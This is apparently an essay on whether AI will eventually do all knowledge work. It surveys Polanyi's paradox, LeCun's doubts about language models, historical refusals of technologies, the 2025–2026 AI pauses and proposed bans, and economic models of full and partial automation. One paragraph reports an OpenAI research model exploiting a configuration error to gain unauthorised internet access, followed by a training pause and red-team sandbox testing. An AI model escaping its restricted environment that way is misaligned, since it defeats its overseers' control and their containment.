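Economists have a less formal reason to doubt that computers can do everything. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "We can know more than we can tell." His example was driving, which nobody learns by studying the theory of the motorcar. The economist David Autor's 2014 paper, *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, argues that this remark anticipated much of the history of computerisation. For most of that history, programmers had to spell out the rules of a task before a computer could follow them, so they could not automate a task if the people who did it could not state its rules. Autor warned that the fact that computers are everywhere does not mean they suit every task.

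Polanyi's paradox, that people cannot fully explain many of their own skills, makes it hard to write rules for a machine to follow. Machine learning largely avoids this problem. Developers can train a network to recognise dogs from many labelled photographs without explaining how to recognise one. The network learns a skill that they cannot put into words, much as people learn to drive.

People pass on unspoken knowledge in a similar way. The accountant's junior colleague learns which entries look doubtful by working on real accounts while the accountant corrects her. If people had to state knowledge before passing it on, she could not learn it either. The accountant's brain also stores what the accountant cannot explain, so the knowledge already exists in physical form.

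The paradox still leaves a problem of missing evidence. A ledger records that the accountant rejected an entry, but not the hesitation in the client's voice that made her look twice. Landgrebe and Smith go further and say that no suitable training data could ever exist for unconscious practical intelligence. That claim is hard to justify, because apprentices acquire such skills from correction and from what they see and hear, and a machine could receive all of this too. Most knowledge work already passes through a computer, which makes it easier to record than carpentry or nursing. But recording still takes time and money, and some workers and clients will refuse it.

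### Whether language models are the wrong path

Some researchers think machines can match people, but not through large language models, today's leading method. The most prominent is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him as saying that these models will become more useful wherever writing code can help, but are "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". His main reason, according to Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about* (2026), is that they are confined to language and do not understand the physical world. He also criticizes them for having no lasting memory of their interactions.

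Yann LeCun does not conclude that human-level AI is impossible. His company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to build "world models", which learn from data such as video to predict what will happen next and choose actions accordingly. In Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), he says that this approach could lead to more intelligent systems, "perhaps all the way to human intelligence", though not next year. At the same event in June, he was milder about language models and called improving them "kind of a slow way". *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that a month later he was again explaining why he thinks they are a dead end.

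If LeCun is right, companies are putting most of their effort into a method that won't produce human-level AI, which will come later than they expect. It could still come, because the brain shows that a physical system can do the work without being a language model. His criticism may also matter less for office work than for intelligence in general. A system with a poor grasp of the physical world might still prepare tax returns very well, although it would probably struggle to advise a factory on its machinery.

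Doubts about one method should lower a person's estimate that machines will eventually be able to do all knowledge work only to the extent that the person also doubts the alternatives. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives language models a 40% chance of eventually having this ability, and gives other methods a 90% chance if language models fail. The chance that some method succeeds is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 94%. If LeCun persuades this person that language models have no chance, the total falls only to 90%, even if the expected date moves back by decades. If the person gave the other methods only a 30% chance, the total would fall from 58% to 30%.

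The brain shows that a working design exists, which is a reason to put the chance that other methods will succeed well above zero, but it does not justify 90%. If several very different methods each failed after decades of well-funded work, that would be a reason to lower the estimate, even though the brain would still show that the work is physically possible.

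## Whether societies can refuse a technology that works

Even if machines could do all knowledge work, people might decide not to build them. Barnett and colleagues deny that anyone has this choice, and think that even the order in which technologies arrive is roughly fixed. Their company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply, so they gain if readers agree. That is a good reason to check their examples, although it doesn't make the argument wrong.

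### Inventions that several people made at once

Most inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope until people had learned to grind lenses, and once lens grinders were common, somebody was likely to build one. If technology develops like this, different people should often invent the same thing at about the same time, and they do. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately found the process that still produces the world's aluminium. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice describing almost the same design. The sociologist Robert K. Merton concluded that it is normal in science for more than one person to make the same discovery independently.

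Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. Based on the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue, they estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained it in 2022.

These cases are good evidence that no single inventor can keep a technology from the world. If Bell had given up, people would still have had telephones. The cases are weaker evidence about what happens when a whole society objects, because hardly anybody in 1876 wanted to prevent the telephone. They also come from a list of things people did invent, which leaves out any technology that a society stopped from being invented.

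Barnett and his co-founders also compare civilisations that had no contact with each other, and infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet they too had irrigated farms, street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army. But the Aztecs had no carts, probably because they had no horses or oxen to pull them, even though people in Mesoamerica had put wheels on small clay figures. The technologies a society finds worth developing depend on its circumstances, and the comparison does not rule out that these include its laws and beliefs.

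### The rule about substitutes

Governments have held back some technologies. Barnett and colleagues argue that this is easy when something else does the job about as well for nearly the same price, but they expect any attempt to fail when the technology offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing presses but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad.

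They expect AI to raise productivity in almost every industry, so they think a country that refused it would soon fall far behind. They also expect AI that replaces workers to outcompete AI that assists them. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, but a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once.

The rule is much weaker than the claim that human choices make no difference, because it allows for refusals and specifies when to expect them. It can therefore be checked against cases.

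Nuclear power is a good example of a working technology that some societies have refused. Several countries have stopped building reactors or closed the ones they had. AI Impacts, a research group that collects cases of restraint, estimates that this costs $1 billion to $10 billion and causes 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year. But those countries could burn coal or gas instead, so nobody had to go without electricity, and other countries went on building reactors.

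Barnett and his co-founders call nuclear weapons the proper test of whether societies can refuse a technology, because nothing else is nearly as powerful. Nobody prevented their invention, but states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they started or considered, and only nine states have the weapons today. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, writes in *Differential Technology Development* that the weapons have not spread further because governments could still restrict the raw materials and key components after the general secrets got out, and that political pressure mattered more than law. Some of the states that gave up their programmes could also rely on an American promise to defend them, which was a kind of substitute for having the weapons.

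Most of the countries that could have built nuclear weapons never did, which gives some encouragement to anyone hoping to prevent the deployment endpoint. But some countries did build them, and this is a bad sign for preventing the capability endpoint, which a single developer could reach.

The United States' attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s is an example of a failed ban. The government classified strong encryption as a munition, prosecuted developers, and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have let it read messages. These efforts collapsed within five years because encryption is computer code, which anyone could send across a border.

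Human cloning looks like a technology that societies have persistently refused. Sandberg thinks the bans succeeded simply because very few people want to clone anybody. Barnett and his co-founders largely agree, since a cloned child would take decades to give a country any advantage. But low demand may come from a moral judgement. Around 1900 many intellectuals favoured breeding better human beings and would have expected later generations to use any technique that made it possible. Some of those techniques now exist, and most researchers who could use them think doing so would be wrong. If values can remove the demand for a technology, incentives alone do not determine what people build.

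Biological weapons are a harder example for both sides to use. Most states have joined a treaty that bans them, but the treaty has no body to enforce it, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after signing. Sandberg still thinks the strong taboo has reduced the spread of these weapons, at least for now. Nuclear weapons may also have helped limit it, because a state that has them gains little from anthrax as a deterrent.

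### Two refusals that the rule does not explain so easily

No large country has used geoengineering to limit global warming, even though the estimated benefits far exceed the direct costs. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), putting reflective particles into the stratosphere could stop or reverse warming for $1 billion to $10 billion a year in direct costs. The worldwide benefits would be roughly $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, or at least $100 for every dollar spent. A large country would gain at least tens of billions of dollars a year, so it could come out ahead even if it paid for everything itself. Countries have held back because too little research exists to show that the risks are small. Most climate scientists oppose that research, and some environmental groups campaign against particular experiments.

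Barnett and his co-founders could fairly reply that a country that does nothing still shares in the cooling, so no country falls behind by refusing. Their rule therefore depends on rivalry as much as on the size of the benefit.

Vaccine challenge trials are a better counterexample. In these trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. AI Impacts estimates that avoiding them during the COVID-19 pandemic cost $1 trillion to $10 trillion and led to between 100,000 and a million deaths. A country with an early vaccine could also have reopened before its rivals. Even so, regulators have nearly eliminated the method, according to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. The estimates are rough, and the refusal only delayed vaccines, since companies produced them through ordinary trials. But it shows that established institutions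 can turn down something very valuable during an emergency.

Sandberg concludes from his cases that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when small groups can develop the technology cheaply out of sight, when the incentives are strong, and when many parties have a say. None of the bans he studied worked perfectly.

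AI has some features that make a technology easier to ban and others that make it harder. Training the most advanced models takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide. But many people want the results, and several companies and at least two rival states would have to agree to stop. A finished model is also a set of files, so anyone who obtains it can copy it, as with encryption software. A ban would probably have the best chance if governments treated advanced chips as they have treated enriched uranium, because chips are physical objects that few factories can make.

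### Technologies that nobody built

Refusal looks rarer than it is because historians can study every technology that people built, while one that people considered and dropped may be recorded only in committee minutes. Suppose people wanted 100 technologies, built 70 and refused 30. If historians know about all 70 but only six of the refusals, they will conclude that people refuse about 8% of the technologies they want, when the true figure is 30%.

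Societies are known to have abandoned some technologies and left others unbuilt. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. Soviet officials cancelled OGAS, a planned national computer network. The physicist Edward Teller wanted to design a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it.

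Lists of this kind can also make refusal look too common, because people drop many ideas that would not have worked. Electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century. Some historians blame buyers who thought petrol cars were more masculine, but the batteries were also poor. Teller's bomb would have given the United States little that its existing bombs did not. A case counts as refusal only if the technology would have worked and somebody would have gained from using it. Historians often cannot establish either for a technology that was never built.

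It is also hard to distinguish a permanent refusal from a delay. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because dairy farmers lobbied against it, as Sandberg notes. Someone writing in 1930 could have called the ban a successful refusal, but it turned out to be a delay. The refusal to clone humans might also prove temporary. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, which made human cloning look feasible. If a worldwide refusal had a 2% chance of breaking down each year, it would have a 55% chance of lasting 30 years, but less than a 2% chance of lasting 200. So 30 years without a cloned human is weak evidence that the refusal is permanent.

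Barnett and colleagues themselves make this point about cloning, but it weakens their position. If they can treat every refusal that still holds as a delay that has not yet ended, no case could count against them. The history gives little support to the claim that refusal is impossible, but it also contains no example of the whole world permanently giving up something as useful as AI is likely to be.

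### Why a neglected technology might arrive anyway

The best-known version of the general idea behind technological inevitability is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture". In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectures that humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology", as long as scientific and technological development does not effectively cease.

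His reason is that progress elsewhere makes neglected technologies easier to develop, until better instruments and wider knowledge leave so little work that a tiny effort is enough. Suppose training a certain kind of AI costs $1 billion and is banned, but computing and training methods keep improving and the cost halves every two years. After 20 years it would be about $1 million. Inspectors who once had to watch a few data centres would then have to watch thousands of companies and universities. A lasting ban would therefore have to cover improvements in chips and training methods as well as AI itself.

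Bostrom presents this as a conjecture and explains how it could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach even with endless effort, or it might be within reach but never developed, even though research in general continues. People who want a permanent ban on advanced AI hope for the second possibility, which the conjecture rules out.

Delays can be very long. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer in the 1820s, and most of it went unbuilt until 1991, although Sandberg notes that engineers of Babbage's time could probably have made the parts accurately enough.

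The conjecture is about capabilities, so even if it is true, it supports at most the capability endpoint, not full automation. Bostrom says that obtaining a capability does not mean people will use it in a particular way, or at all.

### Competition as the force behind adoption

A determinist must explain why people cannot refuse a technology that works. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argues that competition forces them to adopt it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he agreed with historians who reject determinism that technology only opens a door, but added that "military–economic competition" forces people through it. He argues that if one group gains an advantage from a technology, other groups must eventually adopt it or lose their resources to the group that did.

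Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years. They brought the country's gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns. Guns and gunsmiths survived throughout the period, so Dafoe overstates the case when he says the Japanese lost the technology. But Japan did fall far behind Western armies. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, and Japan then set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

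Japan's choice lasted about two centuries and ended when outsiders arrived. If every major power had made the same choice, nobody would have come to end it. Competition therefore makes one country's refusal fragile, but it is much less of a threat to an agreement that includes all the serious rivals and that they can verify. Dafoe himself told 80,000 Hours that military competition has declined and that the world now has much more of a common culture, which could weaken competitive pressure.

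Dafoe also attributes scholars' strong disagreement about determinism to the timescales they study. Researchers who study particular decisions see people arguing over designs and find plenty of choice, while those who study centuries see steady trends and find little. He compares this with waves. Somebody who studies the ripples made by wind and stones might laugh at the idea that the Moon matters, but the Moon moves the tides. Both groups can be right about what they study. Whether AI ever does all knowledge work is a question about the long run, where choice has the least influence.

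Competitive pressure to automate weakens, however, as automation nears completion. Suppose a country automates 99% of its knowledge work but insists on human judges and teachers, and this makes it 1% poorer than a rival with no such rule. If both economies grow by 5% a year, the country stays about eleven weeks behind. It would not lose a war over that gap, which would matter only if the remaining workers also slowed growth in the rest of the economy. Competition can explain why countries would automate most of their knowledge work, but a country could keep some of it for people at little risk.

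### Choosing a direction instead of refusing

Societies might also influence which kind of AI companies build. In their book *Power and Progress*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that technology "does not have a preordained direction". Gans identifies this as their most important claim in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*. In *The Future Of AI Depends On The Choices We Make* (geopolitique.eu, 2024), Acemoglu says that whether technology brings shared prosperity depends on institutions, the type of technology and who controls it.

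In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call for more AI that extends people's judgement, helps them learn skills and gives them new tasks. They think companies invest too little in it because of badly aligned incentives, because early choices shape later ones, and because of what they call a "pro-automation ideology". They consider nine kinds of policy that could change this, including tax reform, antitrust enforcement and legal protection for workers' expertise.

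How long such a change would last depends on why companies neglect this kind of AI. If they neglect it by mistake, or because the tax code favours machines over wages, no one will have a reason to go back once the problem is corrected. If AI that replaces workers is cheaper, companies and countries will keep looking for ways around the policy. Barnett and colleagues expect the second outcome. They agree that AI will assist workers in the short run, but they think this is only because its abilities are still limited.

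Noah Smith, an economics writer, is unconvinced for a different reason. In his *Book Review* of *Power and Progress*, he doubts that anyone needs to steer innovation away from automation. Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, thinks such steering is possible. *Technocalvinism*, his reply to the Mechanize essay, rejects total determinism and argues that developers can advance some technologies ahead of others.

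Societies can more easily change the order in which types of AI arrive than the final result. If AI that assists workers comes before AI that replaces them, people may have decades to write laws and form habits that protect human work, and some of these might last. But steering development this way does not by itself remove the option of replacing people later, so it probably mainly delays automation.

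### Pauses and proposed bans in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the development of AI smarter than people. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 also calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The prohibition would be a delay if both conditions were eventually met, and a permanent refusal otherwise. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 and the 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, are about the speed of AI development.

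Companies have also stopped work briefly. In September 2026 an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the stronger isolation the company now uses, including offline environments. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

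The pause shows that a leading company will interrupt valuable work when it worries about its own models. But OpenAI paused to make training safe enough to continue, and it decided for itself when to restart. Three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had not verified OpenAI's repairs to other weaknesses they had found earlier in the year. OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic has had its own pauses, but neither company has given up developing more capable AI.

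Governments have done less to slow development. President Trump and President Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up an alert system for serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that a wider dialogue would meet by November. But Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This is the pressure Dafoe describes, since a president who fears losing to a rival sees restraint as a disadvantage.

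On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he wanted the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". A summit in Shenzhen the following week was due to advance the dialogue. Bessent also expected the two countries to keep competing, and the plans he described would not limit what either may build.

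A direct channel could still make a later agreement easier, because if both countries refused the technology, each would need a way to check on the other. There is a precedent for this. To prove that it was giving up nuclear bombers, the United States cut some of them into pieces and left them where Soviet observers could see them. A new agreement could let each government inspect the other's data centres, or require both to destroy equal numbers of chips, although software that makes better use of the remaining chips would be much harder to check.

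So far these measures only delay the technology or prepare for a decision that nobody has made. Even a permanent ban on superintelligence might not prevent full automation, because AI only has to match human workers to replace them. Governments could enforce the ban and still allow software that does everything an accountant does.

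## Economic models of full and partial replacement

Even if software can do everything an accountant does and the law allows it, the accountant's employer still has to decide whether to use it. Economists have modelled that decision for single tasks and for whole economies. In several of these models, people keep doing some of the work even though machines could do all of it, but their pay depends on what the machines would cost.

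### An economy with unlimited computing power

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models the long run under two assumptions. The first is that computers, given enough computing power, can do every kind of work, including physical work through machines they control. The second is that the world's computing power keeps growing without limit.

He writes the amount of one kind of work that gets done as

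X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω) / α(ω)

Here ω is the kind of work, L(ω) is the number of people doing it, Q(ω) is the computing power that firms devote to it, and α(ω) is the computing power needed to match one person. If matching one bookkeeper takes 50 units, then ten bookkeepers and 200 units together do the work of 14 bookkeepers. If α(ω) were infinite, no amount of computing power could do the work. The first assumption is that every α(ω) eventually becomes finite.

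Restrepo divides work into "bottleneck" and "supplementary" work. Output cannot keep growing unless the amount of bottleneck work also keeps growing or its value rises without limit. His examples of bottleneck work include producing energy, delivering goods, doing science and making decisions. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level while the rest of the economy grows, without becoming ever more expensive. He suggests that it includes literature, design, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps his own work as an academic economist, but he says the boundary depends on what people in the future want.

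In the long run, computers do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose only people made decisions and computers did everything else. The number of people is roughly fixed, so as computing power grew, decisions would become scarce compared with everything else and their price would keep rising. But the computing needed to make a decision is finite, so at some point having computers make decisions would cost less than paying people to make them. The same reasoning applies to every other kind of bottleneck work, but not to supplementary work, whose price may never rise far enough to justify the computing.

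Once computers work on every bottleneck, an extra worker is valuable only because she frees computing power for something else. If all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes

Y = A × (Q + Σ CEU(s) × H(s))

Y is output, Q is the world's total computing power, and A is the extra output from one more unit of it. H(s) is the number of people with skill s, and the sign Σ means adding up over all skills. CEU(s), short for "compute-equivalent units", is the computing power it takes to match one of these people at whichever of their tasks is hardest for computers. People and computers now add to output separately, so more computing no longer makes each person more productive. The wage for skill s is

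W(s) = A × CEU(s)

No employer would pay more, because computers could do the same work for less. People who do supplementary work that firms have not automated earn less than A × CEU(s), because firms would automate that work too if the wage were higher.

Wages therefore stop rising with the economy, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and all the world's computers about 10²¹. On those figures, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the computing power of all the computers. But he also cites an estimate that computing could one day reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, in which case labour's share of income would be less than one part in 10²⁶.

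Even if wages become a tiny share of a huge economy, they can still provide a decent income. Restrepo argues that total wages would be no lower than before AI, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without it and produce what they used to. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less sure in *Discussion*, a published response to his chapter. They argue that workers already use much automation, so a comparison with a world that had none does not show that they would become better off than they are now. A zone without AI would also need land, energy and minerals, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo concedes that his argument fails if such resources are scarce, although he expects AI to help increase the supply.

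### Why people still have jobs in this model

Restrepo's result does not show that the economy will reach the deployment endpoint, at which nobody employs people for knowledge work. He counts a task as automated if computers do at least some of it, so people can keep doing the same task as long as they cost no more than computers for the same amount of work.

The model also has no unemployment. An extra worker always adds to output, so a firm always gains by hiring her at some wage, and in the model she accepts that wage however low it is. A real accountant would leave the profession if the pay did not cover her rent.

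Some work may also stay entirely human. The examples of supplementary work include three kinds of knowledge worker: judges, designers and customer support staff. If their work is not automated, the reason is cost. Many people can do it, so wages are low, and the computing power needed to replace them earns more elsewhere. The premise about cost would then fail even though the premise about ability held, and even the capability endpoint would never be reached.

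According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo argues that most human work won't be automated, but in the sentence it quotes, he says only that much of today's work "may never be automated". He shows only that this could happen. If all work turned out to be bottleneck work, computers would do some of every kind of work.

### Comparative advantage while computing is scarce

Economists who expect people to keep their jobs often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that a less productive worker still gains by doing the work at which their disadvantage is smallest. Suppose a machine can either earn $500 an hour doing drug research or check 100 invoices an hour. A person can't do drug research but can check ten invoices an hour. The machine is better at both jobs, but checking those ten invoices would take it away from research for six minutes, at a cost of $50.

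The employer therefore gains by hiring the person at any wage below $50 an hour. If she asks for $40, the employer is $10 better off each hour than if the machine checked the invoices. If she asks for $60, the employer uses the machine. In Restrepo's terms, A is $500, α is 0.1, and the most she can earn is $500 × 0.1, or $50 an hour.

The most a person can earn checking invoices can fall as machines become more plentiful or faster at the task. Suppose companies build so many machines that the best remaining use of an extra hour of machine time earns only $50. Checking ten invoices then costs $5 of machine time, so a person who checks ten an hour can earn at most $5 an hour. The limit also falls to $5 if the machine still earns $500 an hour at research but can now check ten invoices in 36 seconds. In both cases, the person keeps her comparative advantage, but her maximum wage falls by 90%.

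In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith says people might keep well-paid jobs however good AI becomes, if something limits the amount of AI but not the number of people. The limit could be a shortage of computing power, or rules on how much land and energy data centres may use. The invoice example partly supports him. If computing became so scarce that an hour of it earned $5,000, the person could earn up to $500 an hour. But the limit would have to last, and while it did, anyone who found a way to make computing cheaper would stand to earn a great deal.

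Comparative advantage also does not guarantee a wage high enough to live on. One participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *AGI will not make labor worthless* points out that the principle determines who should do which task to maximize output, not what anybody is paid. About a billion people in Africa cannot afford a healthy diet today, although all of them have a comparative advantage in something.

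In practice, even a positive wage isn't guaranteed, because employing someone costs more than her wage. A worker who checks invoices also needs a manager, a login, insurance and somebody to correct her mistakes. If these cost her employer $6 an hour and a machine could do her work for $5, the machine would be cheaper even if she worked for nothing. Everyone in Restrepo's model has a job because the model leaves out these costs.

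Restrepo explains why comparative advantage doesn't imply that people and computers will specialise completely, as some writers claim it does. In the usual example with two countries and two goods, only one country has to specialise. If one country is far larger, the small one can't supply enough of either good, so the large one makes both and its costs set the prices. As computing grows, computers become like the large country, so they also do the work that people do, and their costs set its price.

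### Weak links

Another reason to expect that people will still be needed is that output often depends on every step in a process. Suppose a worker produces a report in ten steps that each take an hour, so she finishes one every ten hours. If AI makes nine of the steps instantaneous, she finishes one every hour and output rises tenfold. It cannot rise further while the last step takes an hour. If AI made the nine steps a hundred times faster instead, output would rise only about ninefold.

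If AI removes a fraction s of the time that work originally took, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Removing half the time doubles output, and removing 99% of it raises output a hundredfold.

Once the other nine steps are automated, the tenth becomes much more valuable to automate, even though the worker who does it seems indispensable. Halving the time it takes now doubles output, whereas before it would have raised output by about 5%. If customers want the extra reports, the worker may be very well paid for a while, and the firm will have a much stronger reason to replace her.

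In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Jones (2026) calls the slow steps "weak links". He writes that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will not speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Timothy Taylor agrees that AI's effect on growth will be modest for at least a decade or two (*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, Conversable Economist blog, 2026).

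Others think the delay will be shorter. In the fastest scenario in Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), the economy is growing by 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will come sooner. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to weak links. He notes that Jones and Tonetti also have a projection in which output is only 4% higher by 2040.

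This disagreement is about the speed of growth, and slow growth is compatible with eventual full automation. A weak link protects human knowledge work only while that link is work done by humans. If electricity or land were the last constraint on the economy, growth would still be slow, but the constraint would not preserve any office jobs.

Jones and Tonetti's historical work suggests that human links become more expensive to keep. In the important sectors of the US economy that they studied, machines' productivity at particular tasks grew at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. At that rate, a machine that starts out level with a person is about twice as productive after 24 years. In the slides for a January talk, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), they also assume that the tasks firms automate next are, on average, those with the highest labour costs. Under that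 assumption, firms would target the tenth step next.

In a version economists call "O-ring production", the links differ in quality instead of speed. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. If a product needs ten tasks to go right and each goes right 90% of the time, the product works only about 35% of the time. If AI raises nine of the tasks to 99%, it works about 82% of the time. Raising the tenth task to 99% as well would have added about three percentage points at the start, but now adds eight. A person who does that task better than any machine therefore becomes more valuable, and firms have good reason to keep her, but an equally good reason to replace her once a machine does it better.

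In Restrepo's account of the transition, workers earn a premium when nobody else can do a bottleneck task. If firms have plenty of computing power and are waiting only for better software, they automate the task as soon as the software works, and the premium disappears at once. If firms lack computing power, they automate the task gradually and the premium shrinks over time.

### Physical work and limits on computing

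*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, September 2025) extends the model to allow for physical work that machines cannot do. Moravec's paradox is the observation that walking and handling objects, which people find easy, take far more computing than much of the reasoning people find hard. Restrepo already lets the amount of computing differ from task to task, and Bara's main change is to make it infinite for some physical bottlenecks.

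Labour's share of income then no longer has to fall to zero. In one case Bara multiplies mental and physical work together, each raised to a power, to get total output:

Y = B × C^(1 − b) × P^b

C is the amount of mental work, P is the amount of physical work, B is general productivity, and b is a number between 0 and 1. If only people can do the physical work, they permanently receive a share b of all income.

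In the model, a lasting physical bottleneck raises physical workers' wages but doesn't protect office jobs, because computers still take over all the mental work. Suppose b is one half and the number of physical workers stays the same. When computing power grows a hundredfold, output and physical wages both grow tenfold. But each unit of computing earns only a tenth as much as before, so the most a knowledge worker could charge for competing with it also falls to a tenth. Anyone able to move from an office to physical work would have a strong reason to do so, and the bottleneck could therefore bring the end of human knowledge work closer.

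Bara also considers what happens if computing power stops growing. People would then still do part of a bottleneck task if replacing all of them took more computing power than exists. He applies this to physical tasks, but it could also hold for knowledge work if matching a person took enough computing power. Replacing a billion knowledge workers at 10¹⁶ operations a second each would take 10²⁵ operations a second, about a thousand times Bara's estimate of the capacity of the world's AI computers in 2025. But software might do their work with far less computing power than a brain, and nobody knows how much all knowledge work would take.

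Thompson and colleagues give reasons why growth in computing power could slow. The performance of ordinary processors improved by 52% a year from 1994 to 2003, but by only 4% a year from 2015 to 2018. That slowdown lengthens the time it takes performance to double from under two years to about 18. The graphics chips that run AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits.

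Better software can make up for slower chips. From 2014 to 2023, improved methods made language model training up to 22,000 times more efficient, while better hardware contributed a factor of 45, according to figures that Thompson and colleagues adapt from earlier research. They add that software methods also run into theoretical limits. If chips and methods both stopped improving, the cost of computing would rise in proportion to the amount used. The economy could then settle at a point where people still do many tasks that machines could do, because people do them more cheaply.

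Automation also requires investment. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026), part of that investment comes from workers' savings. If automation cuts wages too quickly, it can reduce the savings that were funding more automation. This risk ends at "breakaway", when income from machines and AI is enough to finance further automation by itself. Automation could therefore stall partway, but the model gives no reason why it must, or why a stall would be permanent.

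### The cost of the last few per cent

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) argues that automating only part of a task is often the cheapest option, even in the long run. Developers can make an AI system more accurate by adding data, computing power and model size, but each gain costs more than the last. When the next gain would cost more than the human work it would save, the firm stops improving the system and pays people to handle what it cannot.

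In a hypothetical example, a firm pays people $100,000 a year to classify documents. A simple AI system costs $1,000 a year and leaves them 20% of the work. Each time the firm halves the remaining human work, the cost of the system quadruples.

| Work left for people | Cost of the AI | Wages | Total for one firm | Total per firm if 100 firms share the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $20,010 |
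| 10% | $4,000 | $10,000 | $14,000 | $10,040 |
| 5% | $16,000 | $5,000 | $21,000 | $5,160 |
| 2.5% | $64,000 | $2,500 | $66,500 | $3,140 |
| 1.25% | $256,000 | $1,250 | $257,250 | $3,810 |

A firm on its own does best to leave 10% of the work to people. If 100 firms share one system, each does best to leave 2.5%. A hundredfold fall in the price of AI would also reduce the human share to 2.5%, and a further hundredfold fall would reduce it to about 0.3%. With a cost curve of this shape, the share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

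Li and colleagues applied their model to computer vision, software that interprets images. They identified 420 tasks that involve it, across 263 occupations, and surveyed 3,778 workers and other experts about how accurate the work has to be. If each firm had to pay for its own system, it would be worth automating work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, mostly through partial automation. If one system could serve the whole economy, that share would rise sharply, and firms that adopted the system would typically automate the large majority of each task.

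The results cover one kind of AI at current technology and prices. Li and colleagues expect the same pattern in language models, because additional spending on development also brings smaller and smaller gains in their accuracy. But developers of general-purpose AI already spread their costs over millions of users, so the last column of the table probably represents typical office work better than the column before it.

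Partial replacement also requires people to be better than the AI at the remaining cases. If AI matches them on those cases before the cost curve gets too steep, it can take over the whole task. If the human share of a job falls to an hour a week, the firm may find it simpler to accept a few more errors than to keep someone on the payroll.

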